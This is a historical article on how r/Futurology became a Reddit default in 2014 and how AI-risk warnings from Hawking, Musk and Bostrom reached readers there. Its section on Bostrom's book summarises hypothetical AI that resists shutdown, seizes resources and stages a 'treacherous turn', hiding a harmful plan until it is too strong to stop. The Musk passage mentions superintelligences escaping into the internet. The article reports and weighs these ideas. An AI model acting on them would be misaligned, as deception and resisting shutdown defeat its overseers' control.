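# r/Futurology as a Reddit default, 2014 to 2017, and the spread of warnings about AI

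## What a default subreddit was, and how r/Futurology became one

r/Futurology is a forum on the website Reddit for news and speculation about the future of technology and society. On 7 May 2014 Reddit made it a "default". From that day the site subscribed every new account to it automatically, and its most popular posts could appear on the homepage of people who had no account at all. It stayed a default until Reddit abandoned the system in 2017. During the same three years the physicist Stephen Hawking, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought to a general audience the idea that advanced artificial intelligence could be dangerous, possibly to the survival of the human species. Reddit was one of the places where that audience met the idea. How far r/Futurology helped to spread it depends, to begin with, on what default status did for a forum.

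### How Reddit worked

Reddit's users post links, with headlines they write themselves, or their own text, and other users comment underneath. Account holders vote posts and comments up or down, and the score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Kevin Morris, in *How Reddit solved its moderator crisis with an extreme makeover*, described an algorithm that ranked posts by both votes and age, so that new posts replaced older popular ones. The front page is the ranked list that a visitor sees first.

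When Reddit opened in 2005, the front page was its only forum. As the audience grew, there were too many topics for one list, so Reddit split into subreddits, which are forums on a single subject with names written r/Name. Users have been able to create their own since early 2008. According to *Evolution of Reddit* (2014), the 20 biggest subreddits' share of all submissions fell from around 80% in mid-2008 to less than 40% at the end of 2012.

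Volunteers called moderators run each subreddit. They set its rules, remove posts and comments, and ban users or entire websites. Ordinary readers have no say in who moderates. A person becomes a moderator by founding a subreddit or by invitation from an existing moderator, and only moderators who joined earlier can remove them. This seniority rule had a good deal to do with how r/Futurology got the chance to become a default.

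### What default status did

A default subreddit was one that Reddit showed to people who had not chosen any subreddits themselves. In October 2011 Reddit introduced a set of 20 defaults and closed r/reddit.com, the general forum where people had posted whatever fitted nowhere else. The first defaults were the 20 most popular subreddits, according to Motherboard, and Reddit's staff picked the later ones. In 2013 the community manager Alex Angel listed the criteria as traffic, the rate at which subscribers were joining, the average number of users online, and the volume of posts and comments. The list, which Alfonso quoted in the Daily Dot, an online newspaper about internet culture, did not include subject matter.

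Reddit subscribed each new account to every default subreddit, so a new user's front page consisted of posts from those forums until the user changed the subscriptions. Visitors who were not logged in saw a front page drawn from the same forums.

Anyone with an account could unsubscribe, but many never did, as the Daily Dot's *Reddit dumps r/atheism and r/politics from its default homepage* noted in 2013. *Consumers and Curators* (2017) recorded the activity of a group of Reddit users for a year and found that the median participant subscribed to no new subreddits. All 1,018 new subscriptions came from 104 people. This suggests that most people leave their subscriptions alone, though it is only indirect evidence about newcomers because the participants were not a sample of new accounts.

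A default therefore gained readers who had never chosen to follow its subject, which makes its subscriber count easy to misread. r/technology, a default with more than 5 million subscribers, was adding roughly 6,000 a day in early 2014, by the estimate in Gamers Nexus' *Reddit Rocked by Censorship Scandal, /r/Technology Usurped by Newcomers*. Most of those people had presumably done nothing except open a Reddit account. In *Better When It Was Smaller?*, Lin, Salehi and colleagues (2017) preferred to count monthly active users, meaning accounts that posted at least one comment in a subreddit in a given month. In all ten defaults they studied, which did not include r/Futurology, subscriber totals rose sharply and kept rising. The number of active users also jumped, but in some subreddits it then stopped growing, and in r/books it fell by about 8.5% over the year after the subreddit became a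 default. Counting only commenters understates the audience, because it leaves out people who read without commenting, and they matter a great deal to the spread of an idea.

### r/Futurology before May 2014

*Meet Reddit’s newest ‘front page’ community, r/futurology*, a profile by Fernando Alfonso, reported that in April 2014 the subreddit was two years old and had about 163,000 subscribers and 28 moderators. Its founder and top moderator went by the name Xenophon1. The forum described itself as devoted to futures studies and to "speculation about the development of humanity, technology, and civilization". In May the Daily Dot quoted the description again, this time with the speculation described as "evidence-based".

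Before Reddit made r/Futurology a default, the forum's readers voted mainly for cheerful science news rather than posts about AI. Eight of its ten most popular posts were "Science Summary of The Week" infographics, in which a user called sourcecode12 presented the week's research news in a single image. The second most popular post was a thread about r/technology, whose moderators had banned the word "Tesla" from headlines.

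People who worked on AI risk had nevertheless been there early. In August 2012 Luke Muehlhauser held an AMA ("ask me anything"), a public session in which a guest answers Reddit users' questions, for the r/Futurology community. He was then chief executive of the Singularity Institute, a non-profit in the San Francisco Bay Area that worked on making smarter-than-human AI safe. The picture at the top of r/Futurology was also his, put together for the cover of an ebook, *Facing the Singularity*. *Luke is doing an AMA on Reddit* (Spurlock, 2012) announced the session on 15 August on LessWrong, a group blog about rationality with close ties to the institute.

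The thread ran to 2,134 comments, 95 of them replies from Muehlhauser, and it contained most of the argument that a much larger public would hear two years later. The argument was that an AI does what its mathematics specifies, and nobody knows how to specify precisely enough the very particular set of things humans want. A superhuman AI built without solving that problem would, by default, arrange the world for some other end and use up the resources that people need, and people would lose any contest with it. The proposed remedy was to finish the safety research before anyone built such a machine. Muehlhauser said that fewer than five people in the world were doing serious technical work on that research full time, and that superhuman AI was most likely to arrive around 2060, with wide uncertainty. One answer also mentioned a forthcoming scholarly book by Bostrom on machine superintelligence.

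Some readers were alarmed. One asked, in a comment that reached a score of 167, "Shouldn't we be steering away from this kind of entity, perhaps?" Another argued that human values differ too much, and change too much between generations, for anyone to combine them into a goal for a machine. Muehlhauser conceded that the project might be incoherent but thought it was too early to know. Another commenter compared the AI researchers of the day to medieval alchemists trying to grow a miniature human in a flask, and complained that futurists mistook raw computing power for intelligence. Muehlhauser agreed that software was the likelier bottleneck but disagreed that the field had made no progress. Many readers asked about other things, such as how long they would live or when they could expect sex robots.

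According to comments on LessWrong under *Luke is doing an AMA on Reddit*, r/Futurology had tripled from around 6,000 subscribers in a few months, largely because of one thread featured on r/bestof, a subreddit for Reddit's best comments. Several commenters were struck by how far the questions were from what LessWrong regulars took for granted, and one hoped that the gap between futurologists and the general public was not as wide. Another was surprised to see the AMA announced on Reddit's front page. So a discussion of AI risk could occasionally reach the front page in 2012 without default status. The forum then grew about ninefold in twenty months, from roughly 18,000 subscribers to 163,000, and nearly all of those subscribers had joined by choice.

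### The r/technology affair

r/Futurology owed its promotion to a scandal in another forum, and the scandal had nothing to do with AI. In late March 2014 users of r/technology found out that its moderators had been removing posts with "Tesla" in the title for nearly three months. On 14 April two users uncovered a longer list of forbidden headline words, which a bot enforced without any public notice. "NSA", "Snowden", "Bitcoin", "Comcast" and "net neutrality" were all on it. Alfonso put the list at 50 terms. The BBC, in *Reddit downgrades technology community after censorship*, reported that the first post had named 20 and that others came to light later.

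The moderators blamed overwork. One of them, agentlame, told Alfonso in *Reddit strips r/technology's default status amid moderator turmoil* that the team had too few active members and that rule-breaking posts could reach the front page in less than an hour. This defence has some merit. r/technology had about ten moderators for more than 5 million subscribers, or one for every 500,000, while r/Futurology had one for every 5,800. One of r/technology's inactive moderators was Alexis Ohanian, a co-founder of Reddit, who resigned as moderator after the list became public.

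The moderators then split into rival factions, which spent several days adding and removing people, since senior moderators could remove junior ones without asking anyone. On 17 April Reddit took away r/technology's default status. Victoria Taylor, the company's director of communications, told the BBC that the team had "lost focus of what they were there to do: moderate effectively". A moderator of a subreddit about censorship remarked that Reddit's staff had never spoken out against censorship itself. The company's explanation supports this, since it concerned the moderators' squabbling and not the list.

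This left the front page without its main technology forum. On 18 April Xenophon1 appealed for new moderators and presented r/Futurology as the opposite of r/technology, with a team in which "no single mod can act arbitrarily". Soon afterwards Alfonso reported, citing the subreddit's own moderators, that r/Futurology would become the 25th default, but Reddit's staff had not confirmed it. Other candidates included r/tech, r/asktechnology and r/hardware, which Gamers Nexus named alongside r/Futurology as forums to watch. Reddit had given r/tech a week of free advertising on r/technology.

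### The change of 7 May 2014

On 7 May Reddit added 26 defaults at once and removed r/AdviceAnimals, a large forum for captioned pictures. This brought the total from 25 to 50, by the Daily Dot's count. The new defaults included r/Futurology, r/space, r/philosophy, r/history, r/Documentaries, r/dataisbeautiful and r/personalfinance, along with forums for jokes, food and horror stories. Angel wrote that Reddit had previously swapped one subreddit for another and now wanted to try something different.

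Morris saw the expansion as a cure for the problem that r/technology had exposed. Since December 2013, Reddit had barred anyone from moderating more than three defaults. Going from 25 defaults to 50 therefore cut the maximum share of the front page's sources that one person could moderate from 12% to 6%. Morris could not tell whether Reddit intended this. The reasons given were about variety and the power of moderators, and there is no sign that anyone at Reddit was thinking of futurism in particular, let alone AI.

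Not every forum welcomed the news. In *Does Reddit's front page ruin good communities?*, O'Neill described a common belief among long-standing users that default status kills good discussion. O'Neill also reported that moderators had learned of the change on the Monday, two days ahead, and been asked to keep it secret. Trolls arrived in r/TwoXChromosomes, a forum for women, within hours. A thread asking for the forum's removal from the defaults gained thousands of votes, but 65% of voters in a later poll opposed removal. r/Futurology was better prepared than most because its moderators had been expecting promotion and recruiting for it for nearly three weeks.

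The effect on traffic was quick, at least where anyone measured it. The data scientist Randal Olson (2014), in *Virality trends in reddit's default subreddits*, happened to be tracking how often posts went viral in various subreddits during the week of the change. r/Art, r/Documentaries, r/mildlyinteresting and r/tifu all saw a huge spike on the day they were promoted. r/dataisbeautiful, which Olson helped to moderate, spiked and then began to fall back, while r/DIY had gained most of its popularity beforehand. Olson did not show data for r/Futurology, and a few days of data from six other subreddits are weak evidence of what happened there.

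Subscriber counts are a safer guide, because Reddit subscribed each new account to all the defaults. r/nottheonion, a forum for real news that reads like satire, had 239,805 subscribers just before the change and over 3 million a year later. r/nosleep, the horror forum, went from about 240,000 to over 2 million in the same period, according to the Community Data Science Collective's *Surviving an “Eternal September”*. r/Futurology received the same new accounts, so it almost certainly grew sharply too.

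Reddit's whole audience was larger still, at about 114 million unique visitors a month in the spring of 2014. That figure is a fair ceiling on the number of people r/Futurology could now reach, but it is far too high as an estimate of its readership. People who already had accounts and had picked their own subscriptions did not get r/Futurology unless they asked for it. Visitors without accounts saw a page that drew on fifty forums, where a post from r/Futurology appeared only if it won enough votes, and many such posts had nothing to do with AI. *Consumers and Curators* found that even those who browsed longest visited an average of 4.8 subreddits in a session, and clicked or voted on posts from only 1.5. But a person skimming the front page could read a headline about killer robots without clicking on it, and neither subscriber counts nor comment counts would reflect that.

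## The warnings of May 2014 to January 2015 and how Reddit carried them

In May 2014, the month r/Futurology became a default, Hawking published an article in The Independent with the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, titled *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence'*. Its starting point was *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas. The four scientists wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history".

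They argued that no law of physics prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. A machine with superhuman intelligence could repeatedly improve its own design, an idea they traced to Irving Good in 1965. They wrote that the short-term effects of AI depend on who controls it, but the long-term effects depend on "whether it can be controlled at all". They saw little serious research on the problem outside four non-profits, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly Muehlhauser's Singularity Institute) and Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

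In their article, Hawking and the others listed what a superhuman machine might be able to do, such as outsmarting financial markets or inventing weapons people could not understand, but gave no reason why it would use these abilities against people. Readers apparently took a reason from films. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* said in October that the article had set off arguments about robots enslaving humanity, though the article never mentioned that idea.

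No scores or comment counts are available for r/Futurology's threads on this article or on any of the warnings that followed it. The surviving reader reactions come from r/science and LessWrong.

### The argument in *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the missing reason. It came out in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September (Chen, 2014, *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*). A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly all domains of interest. Bostrom's argument for fearing one has three premises.

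The first is that a machine could improve itself. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) explained that Bostrom treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At first the effort comes from human developers. Beyond a "crossover point" it comes mainly from the system, so each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next. Intelligence grows exponentially if effort rises in proportion to it and the difficulty stays constant, but only linearly if the difficulty rises as fast as the effort. Bostrom did not rule out a slow transition, but he thought a faster one plausible enough to take seriously, and argued that a single project might then get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world.

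High intelligence is also compatible with almost any goal, a premise that Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means only the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are. Brundage's example was an agent as clever as Einstein whose one final goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. The combination is not contradictory, and designers can build it into a machine, though it is hard to imagine in a person.

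Finally, most goals give a machine reasons to gain resources and resist shutdown, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more computing power and raw materials, and a machine that is switched off or given a different goal will not achieve its current one. Bostrom allowed for exceptions. In an excerpt from the book, published online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, he wrote that an AI may not resist shutdown if it expects its makers to build a successor with similar goals.

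Together, the premises imply that a superintelligence with a carelessly chosen goal would be a catastrophe even if nobody meant harm. Chen retold Bostrom's best-known example, a machine whose goal is to get as many paper clips as possible. It first collects them, then makes itself smarter to collect more, and may eventually turn the whole Earth into a paper-clip factory.

Testing might not reveal the problem in time, because even a long record of good behaviour could be poor evidence of safety. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. An AI told to make its project's sponsor happy would at first do good work. Later it might work out that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would be more reliable, and hide the plan until nobody could stop it.

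Brundage thought the book had shown that people could no longer ignore the risk, but he collected several doubts about the speed of self-improvement. The economist Robin Hanson argued that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no single place to improve it and no obvious way for one project to get far ahead of the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that greater effort, measured by funding, speeds up technology. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that complexity might stop machines from improving further. These are serious objections to a sudden takeover by one machine, but they weaken Bostrom's claims about goals much less, because those claims would also matter if powerful AI arrived slowly.

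### Bostrom answers r/science

On 24 September 2014 Bostrom held an AMA on r/science. A copy of the thread printed about six years later (Bostrom, *Science AMA Series*) shows 523 comments and 85% upvotes. Muehlhauser's 2012 AMA had drawn four times as many comments on r/Futurology, a far smaller subreddit. A bigger forum therefore did not guarantee a bigger discussion, though the comparison is a little unfair because r/science's moderators enforced strict rules on comments.

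The top question in the copy, with a score of 172, challenged the book's foundations. The reader observed that a bear writing about superbears would imagine larger and stronger bears with bigger claws, and would never come up with a human being, and asked why a human's guesses about superintelligence should be any better. Bostrom conceded that they were quite possibly "very naive", and concluded that designers should avoid locking today's misconceptions into a machine and should leave room for "moral growth". This is a good answer about design, but it doesn't really explain why instrumental convergence should escape the same doubt, since that too is a human guess about how a much cleverer mind would behave.

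Another reader asked about the philosopher John Searle, who had just attacked the book in *The New York Review of Books*. Searle held that computers do not really think. Bostrom disagreed, but added that machines could be dangerous either way: "And dead really is dead." None of the premises requires a machine to be conscious, but readers spent much of the thread on Searle's "Chinese room", a thought experiment about whether a person who follows written rules for answering questions in Chinese understands Chinese.

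Bostrom also complained that Searle seemed to think he expected superintelligence soon. Bostrom said he was "fairly agnostic about the time frame". Within two months, the book's most famous admirer gave a much more definite time frame.

### Musk and the demon

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter at the beginning of August, and wrote on 2 August that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Live Science's *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's ‘Biggest Existential Threat’* mentioned the tweet in reporting his next comments, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 October.

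Musk spoke about AI at a symposium for the centenary of MIT's aeronautics department, but only because someone in the audience asked about it. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to the survival of humanity. He was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international, "to make sure that we don't do something very foolish". His best-known line came next, "With artificial intelligence we’re summoning the demon." Musk added that in the stories, the man with the pentagram and the holy water is sure he can control the demon, and it doesn't work out.

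The Daily Dot mentioned the demon in its headline, as did TIME on 27 October in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (Kedmey, 2014). Neither headline mentioned regulation, the one practical suggestion in Musk's answer.

The image keeps Bostrom's worry about control, since the man with the pentagram is overconfident in much the way that Bostrom expected AI developers to be. But it leaves out all three premises. It has no equivalent of self-improvement, and a demon is malicious by nature, whereas the paper-clip machine is dangerous without malice. Musk had come much closer to Bostrom at a Vanity Fair conference that autumn, when he gave the example of a program that is assigned to get rid of spam and concludes that the best way is to get rid of humans. This example illustrates the orthogonality thesis because the program pursues a harmless goal by harmful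 means.

### The comment that Reddit saved

Most of these warnings reached Reddit from somewhere else. In November 2014 the traffic went the other way.

On 14 November Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers discuss each other's ideas, published *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist, had been reading news reports about Musk's and Hawking's fears and thought the whole conversation was misguided. The site's publisher, John Brockman, invited responses of up to 500 words. A response from Musk appeared under the essay but soon disappeared.

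SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* has the fullest text of the warning. Musk wrote that progress in general AI was "close to exponential", and that nobody without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, could have any idea how fast it was. He wrote, "The risk of something seriously dangerous happening is in the five year timeframe ..." He said he was usually in favour of technology and was not crying wolf. The leading AI companies recognised the danger, he wrote, but believed they could control "digital superintelligences" and stop bad ones from escaping into the internet, to which he added, "That remains to be seen..."

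A Reddit user called Buck-Nasty had posted a screenshot of the comment. SlashGear credited Buck-Nasty for the image, and IBTimes' *Elon Musk Warns of 'Seriously Dangerous' Artificial Intelligence in 5 Years* presented its copy as the full post "according to user Buck-Nasty on Reddit". UPI's *Elon Musk thinks robots could turn on us in the next five years* (Benson, 2014) also traced the comment to a visitor who put it on Reddit before it vanished. These reports identified Reddit as the source, but none named the subreddit, so they don't establish that it was r/Futurology.

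In *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader guessed that a crank had written to Edge in Musk's name, and another pointed out that the screenshot would be easy to fake. Musk's representatives confirmed that the words were his, and a spokesperson told the news site Mashable that he had sent them in an email he had not meant for publication.

The press reports then added claims of their own. Business Insider's *ELON MUSK: Killer Robots Will Be Here Within Five Years* changed "something seriously dangerous" to killer robots and presented a risk as a certainty. It also described Musk as posting the comment on Edge himself. The article reproduced most of the comment, so readers could check the wording, but anyone who saw only the headline got a prediction that Musk had not made.

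Musk's comment gives a timetable with hardly any argument, even in its original wording. It mentions superintelligences that might escape, which assumes that they would want to, but Bostrom had tried to explain why they would. The dates did not come from Bostrom either. On LessWrong, where people took AI risk more seriously than almost anywhere else, a reader with a technical background in AI replied that the remaining hurdles were "not 5-10 year hurdles".

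The ten years ended in November 2024. Whether the forecast failed depends on what "something seriously dangerous" meant. One LessWrong reader thought that large job losses or a flood of bots would be enough. Musk's reference to escaping superintelligences suggests that he meant something much bigger, and nothing of that kind had happened by the deadline. In early 2026 he described Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as "just the very early stages of the singularity", the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control (Fortune, 2026).

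Some of Musk's later forecasts were far more cheerful. In January, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Elon Musk says that in 10 to 20 years, work will be optional* that Musk expected AI and robotics to make money irrelevant within 10 to 20 years. When Musk returned to that theme in July, a widely upvoted Reddit thread discussed his record of predictions, according to Fortune (2026).

### What the sceptics answered

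Lanier's essay is the most thorough reply to the warnings from 2014, and part of it applies directly to the comment Musk sent in response. Lanier wrote that people who see exponential progress conclude that they will soon reach the goal, but they can't infer much from acceleration if they don't know how far away the goal is or what lies in between. This is a fair criticism of a five-year forecast based on the speed of current research.

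Lanier's larger claim was that AI is a myth structured like a religion, with a supreme being and an end of days. He thought the myth did harm by leading people to trust recommendation algorithms that nobody could properly test. It also hid the human work behind AI. Automatic translation relied on examples from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them. On killer machines, Lanier asked readers to imagine cheap drones that assassinate people. He argued that it makes no difference to the victims whether terrorists or an algorithm direct the drones, so society should worry about controlling the drones.

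The drone example is a good reply to the "killer robot" headlines, but it doesn't address Bostrom's concern, which was an opponent clever enough to defeat people's attempts to control the dangerous hardware. The example assumes that those attempts would work equally well whoever was directing the hardware. Lanier also relied on the fact that no algorithm of the day was good enough to run such an attack. Brundage complained that many op-eds made the same argument and missed a key point of Bostrom's book, that highly intelligent AI might be decades away but keeping it safe was a big enough challenge to justify serious research already.

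Hawking gave his second warning in a BBC interview on 2 December, and the same article included a reply to it. The BBC had asked him about an upgrade to the system he used to communicate, which included a basic form of AI that learned to suggest his next word. Hawking said such primitive AI had been very useful, but "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said it would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded". As in the May article, he described AI improving itself but didn't discuss its goals. He spoke instead of competition, as if machines and people were rival species. He returned to the subject in an AMA in 2015.

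The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who was less gloomy. Carpenter believed that humans would "remain in charge of the technology for a decently long time" and was betting on a good outcome. But he also expected full AI within the next few decades, and said that nobody could know whether it would help people, ignore them or "conceivably" destroy them. He disagreed with Hawking about the odds, but the headline did not show how much the two had in common. AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) compared Hawking's scenario to the "Terminator" films.

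The neurologist Steven Novella was tired of this sort of coverage. In *The Future Threat of AI*, a blog post of 12 December 2014, he wrote that media alarm about robots recurs periodically, and predicted that famous names would keep this round going for "a day or two". He thought it too early to say what true AI would do, but accepted that machines could quickly surpass human intelligence once they reached it. He wanted safeguards and opposed putting AI in command of weapons. His main fear was that countries would skip such precautions because they expected their enemies to skip them.

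### The open letter and Musk's AMA

The Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, which Musk attended, and then issued an open letter. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The signatories included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, and the president of the main professional association for AI. CSER was another of the four non-profits that Hawking's article had named, and Hawking and Musk were both advisers to it.

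The signatories asked for more research on making AI "robust and beneficial", which they explained as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". An attached document gave examples of research in computer science, law, ethics and economics. The letter contained none of Bostrom's premises and did not mention superintelligence or extinction. It reused a sentence from Hawking's newspaper article, that "everything that civilisation has to offer is a product of human intelligence". Hawking's article soon went on to warn that success in creating AI might be the last event in human history, whereas the letter said that research should help people enjoy the benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls".

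This made the letter easy to sign. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists among its signatories Geoffrey Hinton; Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory; and Bengio, whose doubts about superintelligence appeared in the press that month. A signature meant support for safety research, not necessarily agreement with Bostrom's argument. The signatures did show that the subject had become respectable among people who built AI, which Hawking and Musk could not show by themselves.

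Galef (2015), in *January 2015 Newsletter*, listed 15 outlets that covered the letter, from the Financial Times to Popular Science. At least one headline, CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, was as mild as the letter. Directly below it, however, CIO referred to "concerns over artificial intelligence developing beyond human control", which the signatories had not mentioned. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots reported that on 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants. Brundage noted that $1.5 million of it would go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

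Musk also held an AMA that January on r/IAmA, Reddit's main forum for such sessions. A reader asked whether the singularity was just hype. "The timeframe is not immediate, but we should be concerned," Musk answered, and he called for a lot more work on AI safety. This was far less urgent than the five-year danger in the email two months earlier, and closer to Bostrom's agnosticism. It was one answer among many, and Good Morning America reported it between Musk's taste for whiskey and his plans for Mars. Business Insider's headline was *ELON MUSK: Robots Aren't Going To Kill Us All ... Just Yet*.

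## What readers argued about from 2015 to 2017

On 27 July 2015 Hawking opened an AMA on r/science, where Bostrom had answered questions ten months earlier. Hawking could not easily reply live, so readers had until 4 August to post questions and vote for their favorites, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Got a question for Stephen Hawking?* His opening post, quoted in The Mary Sue's *Stephen Hawking’s Reddit AMA to Focus on Artificial Intelligence*, mentioned the January open letter and his part in a campaign "enabled by Nokia". The campaign's press release, published in AECCafe as *Stephen Hawking Answers Questions About Future Technology*, reported more than nine thousand comments and called the session the third-largest AMA in Reddit's history. Sponsors have a reason to advertise a big number, but even half that many comments would be many times the total for Bostrom's thread.

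Hawking's answers appeared on 8 October. Quartz counted nine, six of them about AI. According to the archived thread, *Stephen Hawking AMA Answers!*, the moderators posted each answer as a separate comment and removed any other top-level comment. So readers could argue underneath an answer but couldn't start a subject of their own.

### The anthill

*Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprinted the six exchanges about AI. The first questioner taught AI and kept having what they called "The Terminator Conversation" with students. The teacher thought the press had exaggerated the danger, because software has no motives and no evil morality. In the teacher's view, the real risk was the same as in any complicated program, which might do something unexpected in an unusual case while ruthlessly optimising a function that people wrote. Students who had read about Hawking and Musk disagreed,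 and the teacher asked Hawking whether the two views could be reconciled.

Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented people like him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence," he wrote. A superintelligent AI would be extremely good at achieving its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals didn't match their own. He asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project. The teacher presumably didn't hate ants, but if there was an anthill in the area to be flooded, "too bad for the ants".

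Hawking's example gives a reason for the harm, which the headlines of 2014 had left out. The goal is clean electricity, which is respectable, and the ants drown because the person pursuing it is powerful and has no reason to consider them. This is Bostrom's argument in a form short enough for a Reddit comment. It also puts Hawking much closer to the teacher than the students supposed, since both were describing a machine that optimises the wrong thing. They differed about how bad the mistake could be. Programmers can usually fix a bug once they notice it, but the ants in Hawking's example have no way to undo the flooding.

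Hawking's example of a dam that floods an anthill explains less well why an AI would have the wrong goals in the first place. An AI's designers would presumably try to make it care about people, whereas the dam's builder never tried to care about ants. Muehlhauser had argued on r/Futurology in 2012 that nobody knows how to specify human values precisely enough. Hawking wrote only that it might take decades to work out how to build AI that is reliably beneficial.

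A biologist raised a sharper objection, asking why an AI would want to take over anything. The biologist argued that species compete for resources because billions of years of selection favoured the ones that reproduced most, and that nothing similar has shaped an AI. Hawking had more or less invited this question by speaking of competition in his BBC interview. He conceded the point about evolution and said that a designed AI could in principle have any goals, but then argued from instrumental convergence, an idea he credited to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. This is a better argument than the one about rival species because it doesn't depend on the AI resembling an animal.

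Hawking was far more cautious about timing than Musk had been in his email of November 2014. He wrote that AI researchers had no consensus, and that readers should not trust anyone who claimed to know that human-level AI would or would not arrive in their lifetime. The threshold to watch for, he wrote, was an AI better than humans at designing AI. He expected the result to be "either the best or worst thing ever to happen to humanity", and wanted the research to start right away rather than "the night before the first strong AI is switched on".

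The press covered this better than the warnings of 2014, at least below the headline. The Independent's headline said that AI "could wipe out humanity when it gets too clever", but the article explained that the machines might kill people by accident and printed the anthill answer almost in full. Quartz led with a different topic from the same thread, robots taking jobs and making society more unequal.

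### Jobs and basic income

Quartz's headline came from Hawking's reply to a reader who asked about "technological unemployment", meaning jobs lost to machines that do the work faster or more cheaply. Hawking said everyone could live in luxurious leisure if people shared the wealth the machines produced, or most people could end up "miserably poor" if the machines' owners successfully lobbied against redistribution. He thought the trend so far was towards the second outcome.

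Most people get their share of what an economy produces through wages. If machines replace workers, the money that used to pay those workers goes to whoever owns the machines, and total output can rise while most incomes fall. Supporters of a basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, wanted income to stop depending on employment. Some proposed funding it with heavy taxes on companies that replaced their staff with robots. These companies could still be very profitable because robots work around the clock without pay.

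One critic of r/Futurology said the forum often discussed automation and basic income. This subject probably suited a general audience better than superintelligence did, because it requires no machine cleverer than a human and anyone with a job can have an opinion about it. Worries about automation and superintelligence are compatible, but a reader could find one convincing and the other silly because they concern different failures. Bostrom feared machines that nobody could control, whereas in Hawking's gloomy economic scenario the machines work as intended and their owners keep the proceeds.

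Ocal and Crowston (2024), in *Framing and Feelings on Social Media*, studied how Reddit users talked about AI and work. They collected 998 post titles and 16,611 comments, written between February 2013 and July 2022, from 15 subreddits that included r/Futurology, r/science and r/technology. Users discussed job losses, which tasks machines would take over or assist with, and the effects on society. The overall attitude was slightly positive, and the most common emotion was curiosity. Half of that period falls after the defaults ended, and the result is an average over all 15 forums, so discussion on r/Futurology in 2015 may have been gloomier or more cheerful. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that Reddit's talk about automation was mostly panic.

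### Weapons, Go and a survey of experts

Autonomous weapons were a third subject. Two days before Hawking's AMA opened, The Christian Science Monitor's *Stephen Hawking on Reddit* suggested that he might discuss how far the law should regulate them. That same week the Future of Life Institute published another open letter, signed by Hawking and Musk, calling for a ban on offensive weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control. Like unemployment, this danger does not require superintelligence. Lanier had described a similar one, cheap assassin drones, in 2014. Hawking did not discuss autonomous weapons in any of his nine answers.

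People had something more concrete to discuss in March 2016, when AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. The match ran in Seoul from 9 to 15 March (*AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol*). Players on r/baduk, the Go subreddit (*baduk* is the game's Korean name), discussed the match in a "mega thread" and Japanese professionals' views of it in another thread. A member of a science-fiction forum linked to both threads on 13 March in *Google DeepMind Beats Go Champion* (2016). Google reported that searches for Go rules and Go boards spiked. The press was more dramatic. The Next Web published *AlphaGo’s victory means the world is about to change* (2016) on the day Lee won his only game.

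The match was some evidence for Musk's 2014 claim about how fast DeepMind was progressing. It gave no evidence about whether a more general machine would have dangerous goals, the part of the argument that readers had found hardest to accept.

r/Futurology itself appears in the record of a survey published in May 2017, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* Katja Grace and her co-authors had asked AI researchers for forecasts. One of the Reddit posts about it quoted the main results, a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at all tasks within 45 years and would automate all human jobs within 120. These figures are hard to fit together, because a machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job. They suggest that the experts' answers depended heavily on how the question was worded, which supports Hawking's advice about people who claim to know.

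Altmetric, a service that tracks where people mention research papers, lists ten Reddit posts that linked to the survey. On 25 May users posted it to three specialist forums, on AI, human-level AI and the problem of controlling it. The next day it reached a subreddit about automation and r/Futurology, which Altmetric lists under its display name, "Future(s) Studies". Another user posted it to r/Futurology again on 30 May. Readers of r/Futurology could therefore find the original paper almost as soon as the specialists did, without waiting for press coverage. However, the list has no scores or comment counts, so it doesn't show how much attention each post received.

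### Measurements of tone

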